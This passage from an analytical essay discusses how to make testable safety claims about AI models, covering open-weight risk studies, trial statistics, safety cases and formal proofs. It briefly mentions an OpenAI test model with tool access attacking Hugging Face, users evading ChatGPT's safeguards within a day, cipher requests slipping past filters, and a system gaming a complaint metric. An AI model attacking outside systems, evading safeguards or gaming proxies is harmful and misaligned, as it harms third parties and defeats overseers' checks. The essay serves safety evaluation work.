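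The most useful part for anyone who wants a definite claim is OpenAI's written justification for accepting the risk, which includes the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons may no longer hold. These conditions are similar to a car supplier's assumptions of use, but a hospital could check them only if it knew what they were. OpenAI promises to publish details of its assessments but does not specifically promise to publish these conditions.

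Under the framework, a model can also become riskier even if its network doesn't change. Where EU law applies, OpenAI will update its report on a model if a new use, or a new connection to the company's systems, seriously undermines the earlier conclusion. OpenAI largely agrees with the critics about harmful manipulation, because it thinks that measures such as monitoring after release may work better against that risk than testing the model beforehand.

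Outsiders can't check most of this by sending a model test questions. They also need to see the filters, the monitoring and how staff respond to alerts. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside groups, including Apollo Research and METR, would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Such access is a better way to check a claim about a whole system, provided the groups can publish unwelcome findings.

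### When anyone can download the model

A developer that publishes a model's weights can attach a licence but can't enforce it, because it can't watch what people do with their copies or cut off a user who breaks the rules. Safeguards outside the model, such as checks by companies that sell DNA, still work, but the developer does not control them.

People can also retrain their copies, so the developer's claim has to cover the modified versions. Let M be the set of models that somebody could make from the published one with a stated amount of money and skill. The developer has to make an inability claim about the whole set, namely that R(m′, c) < t for every model m′ in M and every realistic context c.

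OpenAI tried to support a claim of this kind in August 2025, before it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared these with other models, rather than testing only the version planned for release.

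The modified versions did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had judged below its High level in both fields. In biology, gpt-oss added at most slightly to what people could do with other open models. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

The design is a sensible response to the critics' point about unknown users. A developer doesn't have to predict who will download a model if it can make the most dangerous version itself and show that even this version is not dangerous enough to cause concern. In 2025, few outsiders could have matched OpenAI's experience of training its own models.

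The comparison with o3 is evidence that the model fell below a fixed level of danger, provided OpenAI had judged o3 correctly. The comparison with other open models shows only that this release added little to what people already had, and that does not exempt the model under California's definition of catastrophic risk.

The study also covered only two kinds of harm and used the tools and training methods of 2025. OpenAI's later framework describes a single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what people may eventually get from it. The company can't recall gpt-oss from everyone who has downloaded it, so the margin of safety at release has to remain sufficient over time.

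This test would be much harder for the network behind Fable and Mythos to pass, because Anthropic treated even the weaker Opus 5.5 as reaching its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Fable could be acceptably safe as a product even if publishing its weights would be reckless.

### Release and deployment

The machine-learning researcher Jeremy Howard thinks lawmakers are wrong to treat publishing a model like launching a product. In *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), written during the debate over SB 1047, he distinguishes releasing a model, which means making its weights available, from deploying a system, which means putting a working product into use. A file of weights does nothing until somebody runs it as part of a larger program, so Howard would regulate deployment and leave developers free to release models.

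The distinction explains why one verdict can't cover both Fable and the network inside it. Howard's proposal makes sense for a hospital or a bank, which a regulator can find and inspect. It works less well for a criminal who runs a downloaded model in private, since the regulator may learn about it only after the harm. In that case, the release was the last chance to prevent the harm by controlling the model.

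The attack on Hugging Face came from a model that OpenAI had connected to tools for an internal test. The company had neither published the model nor sold access to it. A rule about deployment would have covered this case only if "deployment" included a company's private use of its own model.

In practice, Anthropic and OpenAI accept much of the critics' argument. If the same network with the same safeguards can be acceptable for approved laboratories but not for the public, then safety in this sense is not intrinsic to the network. Dobbe and Leveson have long argued that engineers should assess the whole system, and these companies now do so at least in part.

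But a developer can make a meaningful safety claim without knowing how its model will be used. Anthropic offers Fable to anyone, for purposes it mostly can't foresee, and can still make a definite claim by specifying the harms, the safeguards and the means of access. How much protection the safeguards must provide also depends on the network itself, since a model that couldn't help an attacker would need no verification programme.

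Open weights are the hardest case for anyone who denies that safety claims about models make sense. A developer who wants to show that publishing a model's weights is safe can rely only on the limits of the model and its possible modifications, and on whatever protection exists in the outside world.

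## What a testable safety claim about a model contains

A developer that publishes a model's weights makes a very different safety claim from one that sells access to a filtered product, but both can write their claims in the same form:

P(h within T | m, c) ≤ θ for every c in C, held with a stated level of confidence

Here m is the model or system, C is the declared class of contexts, h is the harm, T is the period, and θ is the highest probability of the harm that somebody is prepared to tolerate. This extends the earlier R(m, c) < t, with θ instead of t because t looks too much like a time. (It is unrelated to the θ that stood for a model's ability.)

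A testable safety claim needs to state the period it covers, because small risks add up. If each request has a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm and a product gets a million requests a day, its developer should expect about one harm a day. The claim also needs a level of confidence, because nobody can observe a probability directly.

### From a slogan to a claim

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object. "Our model is safe" doesn't yet meet this definition, but a company could revise it in stages until it does.

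1. "Our model is safe." Nothing can refute this, because the company can always reply that it meant something else by "safe".
2. "Version 4.2 of our assistant, with its filters and standing instructions, is safe." Critics now know which product to test, and a failure of the bare network no longer counts against the claim.
3. "Version 4.2 will not give anyone working instructions for making a nerve agent." A single counterexample would refute this, and the company should expect one eventually.
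4. "It will not give them to anyone who uses it through our app, including people who try to trick it." Somebody who steals the weights is now outside the claim.
5. "The probability that it gives anyone such instructions through our app in the next 12 months is at most 1%."
6. "We hold this with 95% confidence, for the reasons in our safety case, and will withdraw it if any of the listed assumptions fails."

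If somebody gets the instructions in the first year, the final version isn't strictly refuted, since events with a probability of 1% do happen, but most people would reasonably stop believing it. The harm in this claim is the release of instructions, which the company can test for. The claim doesn't cover how likely the instructions are to lead to deaths.

The company could make its task much easier by declaring that the assistant is only for recipes. But Janků, Reddel and colleagues argue in *We have no science of safe AI* that the required level of safety should depend on what a model can do rather than on its use. They compare a general-purpose model to a pencil that could turn into a gun at any time, and no theatre would let in such a pencil. They would also examine a drone that can carry heavy payloads as strictly as a military one, even if its maker built it for family photographs.

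This goes a little too far, because a drone locked in a laboratory is less dangerous than one on sale. But it is a good argument for including in C everything people could realistically do with the product, whatever the company intended.

### What clean trials can show

Suppose the company's testers try n times to get the instructions and fail every time. If each attempt has the same probability p of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that is still compatible with this result at the 95% level is the one for which the chance is 5%:

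(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 30,000 clean trials, the company can say with 95% confidence that an attempt succeeds less than once in 10,000 times. This means that if the rate were higher, 30,000 clean trials in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is that low.

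The rule can be used to check informal statements. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, write that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver intervening, its failure rate is "probably" less than one in a million miles. A car with that failure rate would complete a million miles without a failure 37% of the time, so "probably" corresponds to about 63% confidence. At 95% confidence, the rule gives an upper bound of three failures in a million miles.

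Even a rate as low as 1 in 10,000 has to be multiplied by the number of real attempts. The table shows the worst case consistent with each number of clean trials, assuming people make 10,000 attempts a year.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the success rate | Expected successes a year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | Over 99.9% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
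| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 0.01 | 1% |

The company needs about three million clean trials to support, using testing alone, its claim of at most 1% a year. If a person takes one minute to judge each reply, that is 50,000 hours, or about 25 years for one full-time employee. The company will probably use another model to judge the replies, but then it has to allow for the judge's mistakes. If the judge detects half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n.

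A single failure in 30,000 trials raises the 95% bound from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 6,300. If the company then fixes the fault, it needs new trials with different prompts. The earlier trials tested the unfixed product, so the company can't just delete the failure and keep the other 29,999 as evidence. It also can't reuse the same prompts, because it has now adjusted the product to pass them.

Testing safeguards separately can save work if their failures are independent. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if two redundant components each fail at most once in n times, independently, both fail together at most once in n² times. If a request filter and a reply filter each went through 3,000 trials without a failure, the company could bound each failure rate at 1 in 1,000 and, assuming independence, multiply the bounds to get 1 in a million. That takes 6,000 trials instead of the three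 million needed to test the filters together.

But the saving holds only if the two filters fail independently. If a request written in an obscure cipher gets past the first filter, the reply may well be in the same cipher and get past the second. Suppose the second filter misses 1% of the cases that the first has missed, rather than 0.1%. Both then fail once in 100,000 attempts, ten times as often as the company thought. To check for this, the company would need about 3,000 attempts that had already got past the first filter. Only one attempt in 1,000 does, so collecting them would take three million attempts. The company can find them faster by searching for weaknesses in the first filter, but then it is no longer sampling at random.

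### Whether the trials resemble real attempts

The 3/n rule works for drawing balls from an urn, because the next ball comes from the same urn as the earlier ones. For the company's product, it works only if the trials are like a random sample of the attempts people will make later.

Counting near-copies as separate trials breaks this condition. If testers write 300 requests and a program rewords each one 100 times, the company has 30,000 prompts but perhaps only 300 independent ones. In the worst case, the bound is then 1 in 100, not 1 in 10,000.

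Attackers violate the condition more seriously because they choose their attempts. Suppose 99% of real attempts are like the testers' attempts and succeed at most once in 10,000 tries, while the other 1% use a trick no tester thought of, which works half the time. With 10,000 attempts a year, the company should expect about 50 successes from the trick and at most one from everything else. The 30,000 clean trials provide no evidence about the trick.

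This can happen quickly. Dalrymple and colleagues note that ChatGPT was evaluated in detail over several months before its launch, but users got around its precautions within a day. They also mention evidence that people change their behaviour in response to a product. Once drivers are used to self-driving cars, they may become more aggressive around them, so a car's test record could become outdated even if nobody alters the car.

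A rate of 1 in 10,000 is always a rate over some population of attempts, and a reader who doesn't know the population can't apply it. Whoever chooses the trials assumes something about who will use the product and how, so even a purely numerical claim depends on the context of use.

The phrase "every c in C" makes this harder still, because a low average isn't enough. If the company divides its users into 20 groups and wants to show that the rate is under 1 in 10,000 in each, it needs 30,000 clean trials per group, or 600,000 altogether. It must also count users of the unknown trick as one of the contexts, and for them the rate is one in two. A developer can either limit the claim to known methods of attack, which makes it not much use to the public, or give some other reason to think that unknown methods will be rare or won't work.

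### What a safety case adds

The rest of the support for the claim has to come from argument. Lee and colleagues describe the usual structure of a safety case as claims, arguments and evidence. Evidence includes things like test results, and an argument is the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim. People easily leave the argument out. Feakins and colleagues, in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise an earlier template that rests the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" directly on evidence, without explaining why the evidence is enough.

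For the company with three million clean trials, the argument depends on several smaller claims, each with its own evidence.

| What also has to be true | Possible evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The trials resemble real attempts | A comparison with requests the filters have blocked; attacks by outsiders | A new trick spreads online |
| People make at most 10,000 attempts a year | Monitoring of the app | The number of users triples |
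| The judge recognises working instructions | Chemists check a sample of the verdicts | The chemists find failures it missed |
| Nobody uses the model without the filters | A security audit | Somebody steals the weights |
| The product stays the same | Records of every change | A supplier updates the model |

Another million trials would not establish any of these facts, but the company or an auditor can investigate each of them. The stated 95% confidence accounts only for bad luck in the trials and leaves out any doubt about these facts. If the company is 90% sure of each of the five claims in the table, and the claims are independent, it should be only 59% sure that all of them are true.

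The claim about updates is particularly difficult for a company that has built its product on someone else's model. Lee and colleagues note that such models can change without notice, so the company can't assume that the configuration it assessed will stay the same. They propose tools that update the safety case after each test or change, let a government body or accredited third party check it, and store every approved version in a registry. This would at least let people find out which version a published claim was about.

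Lee and colleagues also discuss a common alternative to a fixed θ: arguing that a system is no worse than what it replaces. Their case study is an AI system that helps a government evaluate tenders. Many such tasks have no agreed set of correct answers, so the developer compares the system with the people or software already doing the work. This comparison is often the only practical option, but nobody may ever have shown that the old process was acceptable. If officials unfairly reject one bid in 20, a system that is no worse may also unfairly reject one in 20.

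The aircraft engineer objects that a plane isn't safe merely because it didn't crash when tested, and for the same reason Feakins and colleagues also want evidence from a model's whole life cycle. They say a developer should first try to eliminate a hazard, then reduce the probability or severity of what remains, and finally record the residual risk, which a named person either accepts or decides to reduce further. In their example, a model can provide information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons because of its training data. The developer can't remove all of this material, so it trains the model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests. Some requests still succeed, so it adds deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. The feedback training may also make the model more likely to flatter users, and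 someone has to decide whether to accept that.

This order of work helps with unknown tricks. If a developer removes most of the knowledge needed for nerve agents from the training data, an attacker who defeats the filters will gain less, and the developer can know this without predicting the trick. Evidence about design can therefore support a claim about untested attempts, although it rarely supplies a number.

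Feakins and colleagues' main example is weaker than their criticisms of others. Its top-level goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact, and they support it with controls against weapons knowledge and deceptive behaviour during development, deployment and afterwards. The argument is well organised, but the goal is poorly specified because it includes no probability or time period. Taken literally, one catastrophe at any time would refute it, and no amount of evidence could establish it. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's case on scheming found similar gaps there.

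Feakins and colleagues warn about "paper safety", in which a company writes a safety case to confirm a decision it has already made. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that safety cases have bad effects on how people think and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. A good one is, but a reader often can't tell from the finished document whether it was written that way. A list of findings that would make the developer withdraw the claim is a fairly good sign that it was, because a company that only wanted approval would have little reason to write one.

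### Formal guarantees

The strictest way to support a safety claim is to prove it mathematically. Dalrymple and colleagues call a system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three components.

- A world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
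- A verifier produces a proof, or a reliable upper bound on a probability, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

These correspond closely to the parts of a testable claim. The specification gives h and θ, the world model describes the contexts in C and what would happen in them, and the verifier supplies the confidence. The guarantee applies to an AI agent together with the hardware and software around it. No one needs to understand the network itself, provided that the verifier can check its outputs.

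Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10. Informal testing is level 1 and standardised tests are level 2, so a benchmark like the one from MLCommons would score low. They expect strong guarantees only from level 8 up, where the verifier can at least calculate how much it has not yet covered. At level 9 it gives a bound that is certain to hold if the world model is right, and at level 10 the proof is also short enough for people to read.

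Proofs of this kind now exist for a good deal of ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 small test programs and show that each will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They apply to inputs under 64 megabytes on a modelled RISC-V processor running a modelled version of Linux.

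This is an almost perfect example of a complete claim. It specifies the thing, the conditions, the harm and a tolerated probability of zero. Nobody could have supported it by testing, because the number of possible inputs under 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits.

The project also allows a direct comparison between proof and testing. The test programs came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that looks for bugs by feeding software huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, the team automatically turned these tests into formal specifications. While trying to prove the specifications, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the testing had missed, including one that let certain inputs overflow a buffer in a widely used library. Both methods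 checked the same software for the same harm, so the bugs show how much a long record of clean trials can overlook.

A proof covers only what its specification describes. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, used AI agents at Google DeepMind to prove that the reference code for the messaging protocol Signal has several security properties. One is forward secrecy, which means somebody who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which a computer checked. But people still have to trust about 26,000 lines that state what the code should do and how the processor behaves, and an error in those lines could make a valid proof irrelevant.

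Faults can also lie just outside the proof. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack on a verified data-compression program. The attack exposed a buffer overflow in the runtime, the supporting software the program needs to run, which the proof did not cover. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, published by a company that sells formal verification, argue that as AI makes proofs easy to produce, the difficult part becomes choosing what to prove and under which assumptions.

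That part is very difficult for a general-purpose model, whereas a crash is easy to define for a program on a known processor. Dalrymple and colleagues consider what it would take to guarantee that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on the listener's health, money, family and much else, so the world model would have to be extremely detailed. "Harm" is also vague, since people disagree about borderline cases. A developer could use a measurable substitute, such as how often users complain, but a capable system might reduce complaints without reducing harm.

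Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model only makes them explicit. This is a good reply to anyone who prefers testing. They also argue that if AI systems can plan well enough to endanger humanity, it must be possible to model the world accurately enough to stop them. That doesn't follow so easily, because a proof of safety has to cover every plan, while an attacker needs only one that works. A model that a machine can use also isn't necessarily one that people can check.

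Their suggestion for modelling people has a similar problem. Since nobody can predict exactly what a person will do, the world model can list a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier must show that the system is safe for all of them. For a self-driving car, this might mean allowing for pedestrians moving at any possible speed. For a model that writes emails, the set would have to include someone who adds a link to a fake bank. No useful model could pass, for the same reason as in Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing example. A narrower set would make the proof possible, but only by assuming that nobody behaves that way.

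Even a small chance of error in a world model can greatly weaken a safety guarantee that covers many steps. In a simple example from Dalrymple and colleagues, the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, so a system proved safe for n steps is actually safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1 in 1,000, this lower bound is about 99% for ten steps and about 37% for 1,000 steps.

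Some researchers hope to learn world models from data while measuring the models' errors. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes models that make predictions and can be formally analyzed, so that an agent could detect and correct deviations from its specification. But Yu (2026) reviews 163 works in *Towards Safe World Models* and concludes that accuracy alone does not show that a world model is safe, because errors in observation, memory or planning can lead to unsafe decisions and then persist when the system updates itself.

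Feakins and colleagues doubt that formal methods can cope with general-purpose networks, partly because people have long questioned whether such methods are practical even for modest software. Claude's proofs from October and November 2026 largely resolve the doubt about software, but the doubt about networks remains because the proofs cover compression and text-processing libraries rather than a network like Claude itself.

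In the near future, the most useful formal guarantees may therefore concern the equipment around a model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens and AI chips with a provable off switch. These properties are narrow enough to specify and would hold whichever model an attacker used. One newsletter on guaranteed safe AI has already moved in this direction. In *Can we secure AI with formal methods* (2025), its writer drops the old title as too much like science fiction and turns to easier work on computer security. The writer adds that "guarantee" is the wrong word for a defence made of several imperfect layers.

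### Catastrophes that have never happened

One objection to claims of this form is that, for a new kind of catastrophe, nobody can estimate the probability that is supposed to stay below θ. Insurers can estimate how often houses burn down because many have. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, according to figures that Dalrymple and colleagues cite, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. Engineers could measure this improvement because they had many collapses to count. No AI system has yet caused a pandemic or overthrown a government, so there is no similar record from which to estimate the probability.

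The absence of catastrophes so far is very weak evidence of safety. Language models have been in mass use for about four years. If each year were an independent trial, four years without a catastrophe would rule out, at the 95% confidence level, only an annual probability of catastrophe above 53%. The years also aren't comparable, because the models have become far more capable.

Lee and colleagues add that before a harm has happened, people have to infer its severity as well, which makes it difficult to set a threshold. Feakins and colleagues point out a problem with calculating risk by multiplying probability by severity. The severity of human extinction seems to be infinite, so even a negligible probability gives an infinite risk, and no system would be acceptable. They suggest the British principle that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets a developer stop when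 the cost of further precautions would grossly exceed their benefit. But if the harm is infinite, any reduction in its probability is worth any cost, so the principle needs some other limit.

A better solution is to use societal risk curves, which Dalrymple and colleagues mention. These avoid the multiplication by setting a separate tolerated frequency for each size of accident. A society might accept an accident that kills ten people once in 100 years, and one that kills 10,000 only once in a million years. It can set a very low tolerated frequency for extinction without deciding how many ordinary deaths extinction is equivalent to.

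That settles what probability of catastrophe to tolerate, but a developer still has to estimate the actual probability. The standard method in engineering is a fault tree, which breaks an accident that has never happened into steps that people know more about. For a biological attack, the expected number per year might be the number of people who try, times the share who get useful help from the model, times the share who then succeed in the laboratory, times the share whom nobody stops. The company's trials provide evidence about the share who get useful help, and laboratory trials with novices, such as the one by Hong and colleagues, provide evidence about the share who then succeed in the laboratory.

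The product is only as reliable as its least certain factors. Suppose three of them could each be ten times higher or lower than the best guess. If all three errors went in the same direction, the possible range for the product would span a factor of a million. Independent errors partly cancel, but the likely range still spans a factor of roughly 3,000. A developer whose best guess is one attack in 100,000 years would therefore not have shown that the risk is below one in 10,000 years.

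So the objection succeeds against anyone who presents such a figure as a measurement, but it does not make the claim meaningless. Because people lack frequencies of catastrophes to test the claim against, they have to test the steps instead, and the developer should say which steps it measured and which it guessed.

A regulator could also set its limit on a step that can be measured. It could require that skilled testers get help from the model in fewer than one attempt in 10,000, instead of asking for proof that the model has less than a given chance of contributing to an attack. The developer would know exactly what to show, and the regulator would have to argue that this limit makes attacks rare enough. That seems fair, since a developer can't investigate terrorists or inspect DNA suppliers.

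### A checklist for published claims

Anyone who reads that a model is safe can ask the following.

- Which version is this about, and does the claim cover the bare network or the product with its safeguards?
- Who and what does the declared class leave out, and how likely are those uses?
- Is the harm a bad reply, or something that happens to people afterwards?
- How much risk does the claim allow, over what period, and who chose that limit?
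- How many independent trials were there? If none failed, divide 3 by that number and multiply by the number of real attempts expected in the period.
- Did the people who designed the trials have good evidence about what real users and attackers do?
- If there is a proof, who checked the specification and the assumptions about the surroundings?
- Which figures did somebody measure, and which did somebody guess?
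- What finding would make the developer withdraw the claim, and is anyone outside the company looking for it?
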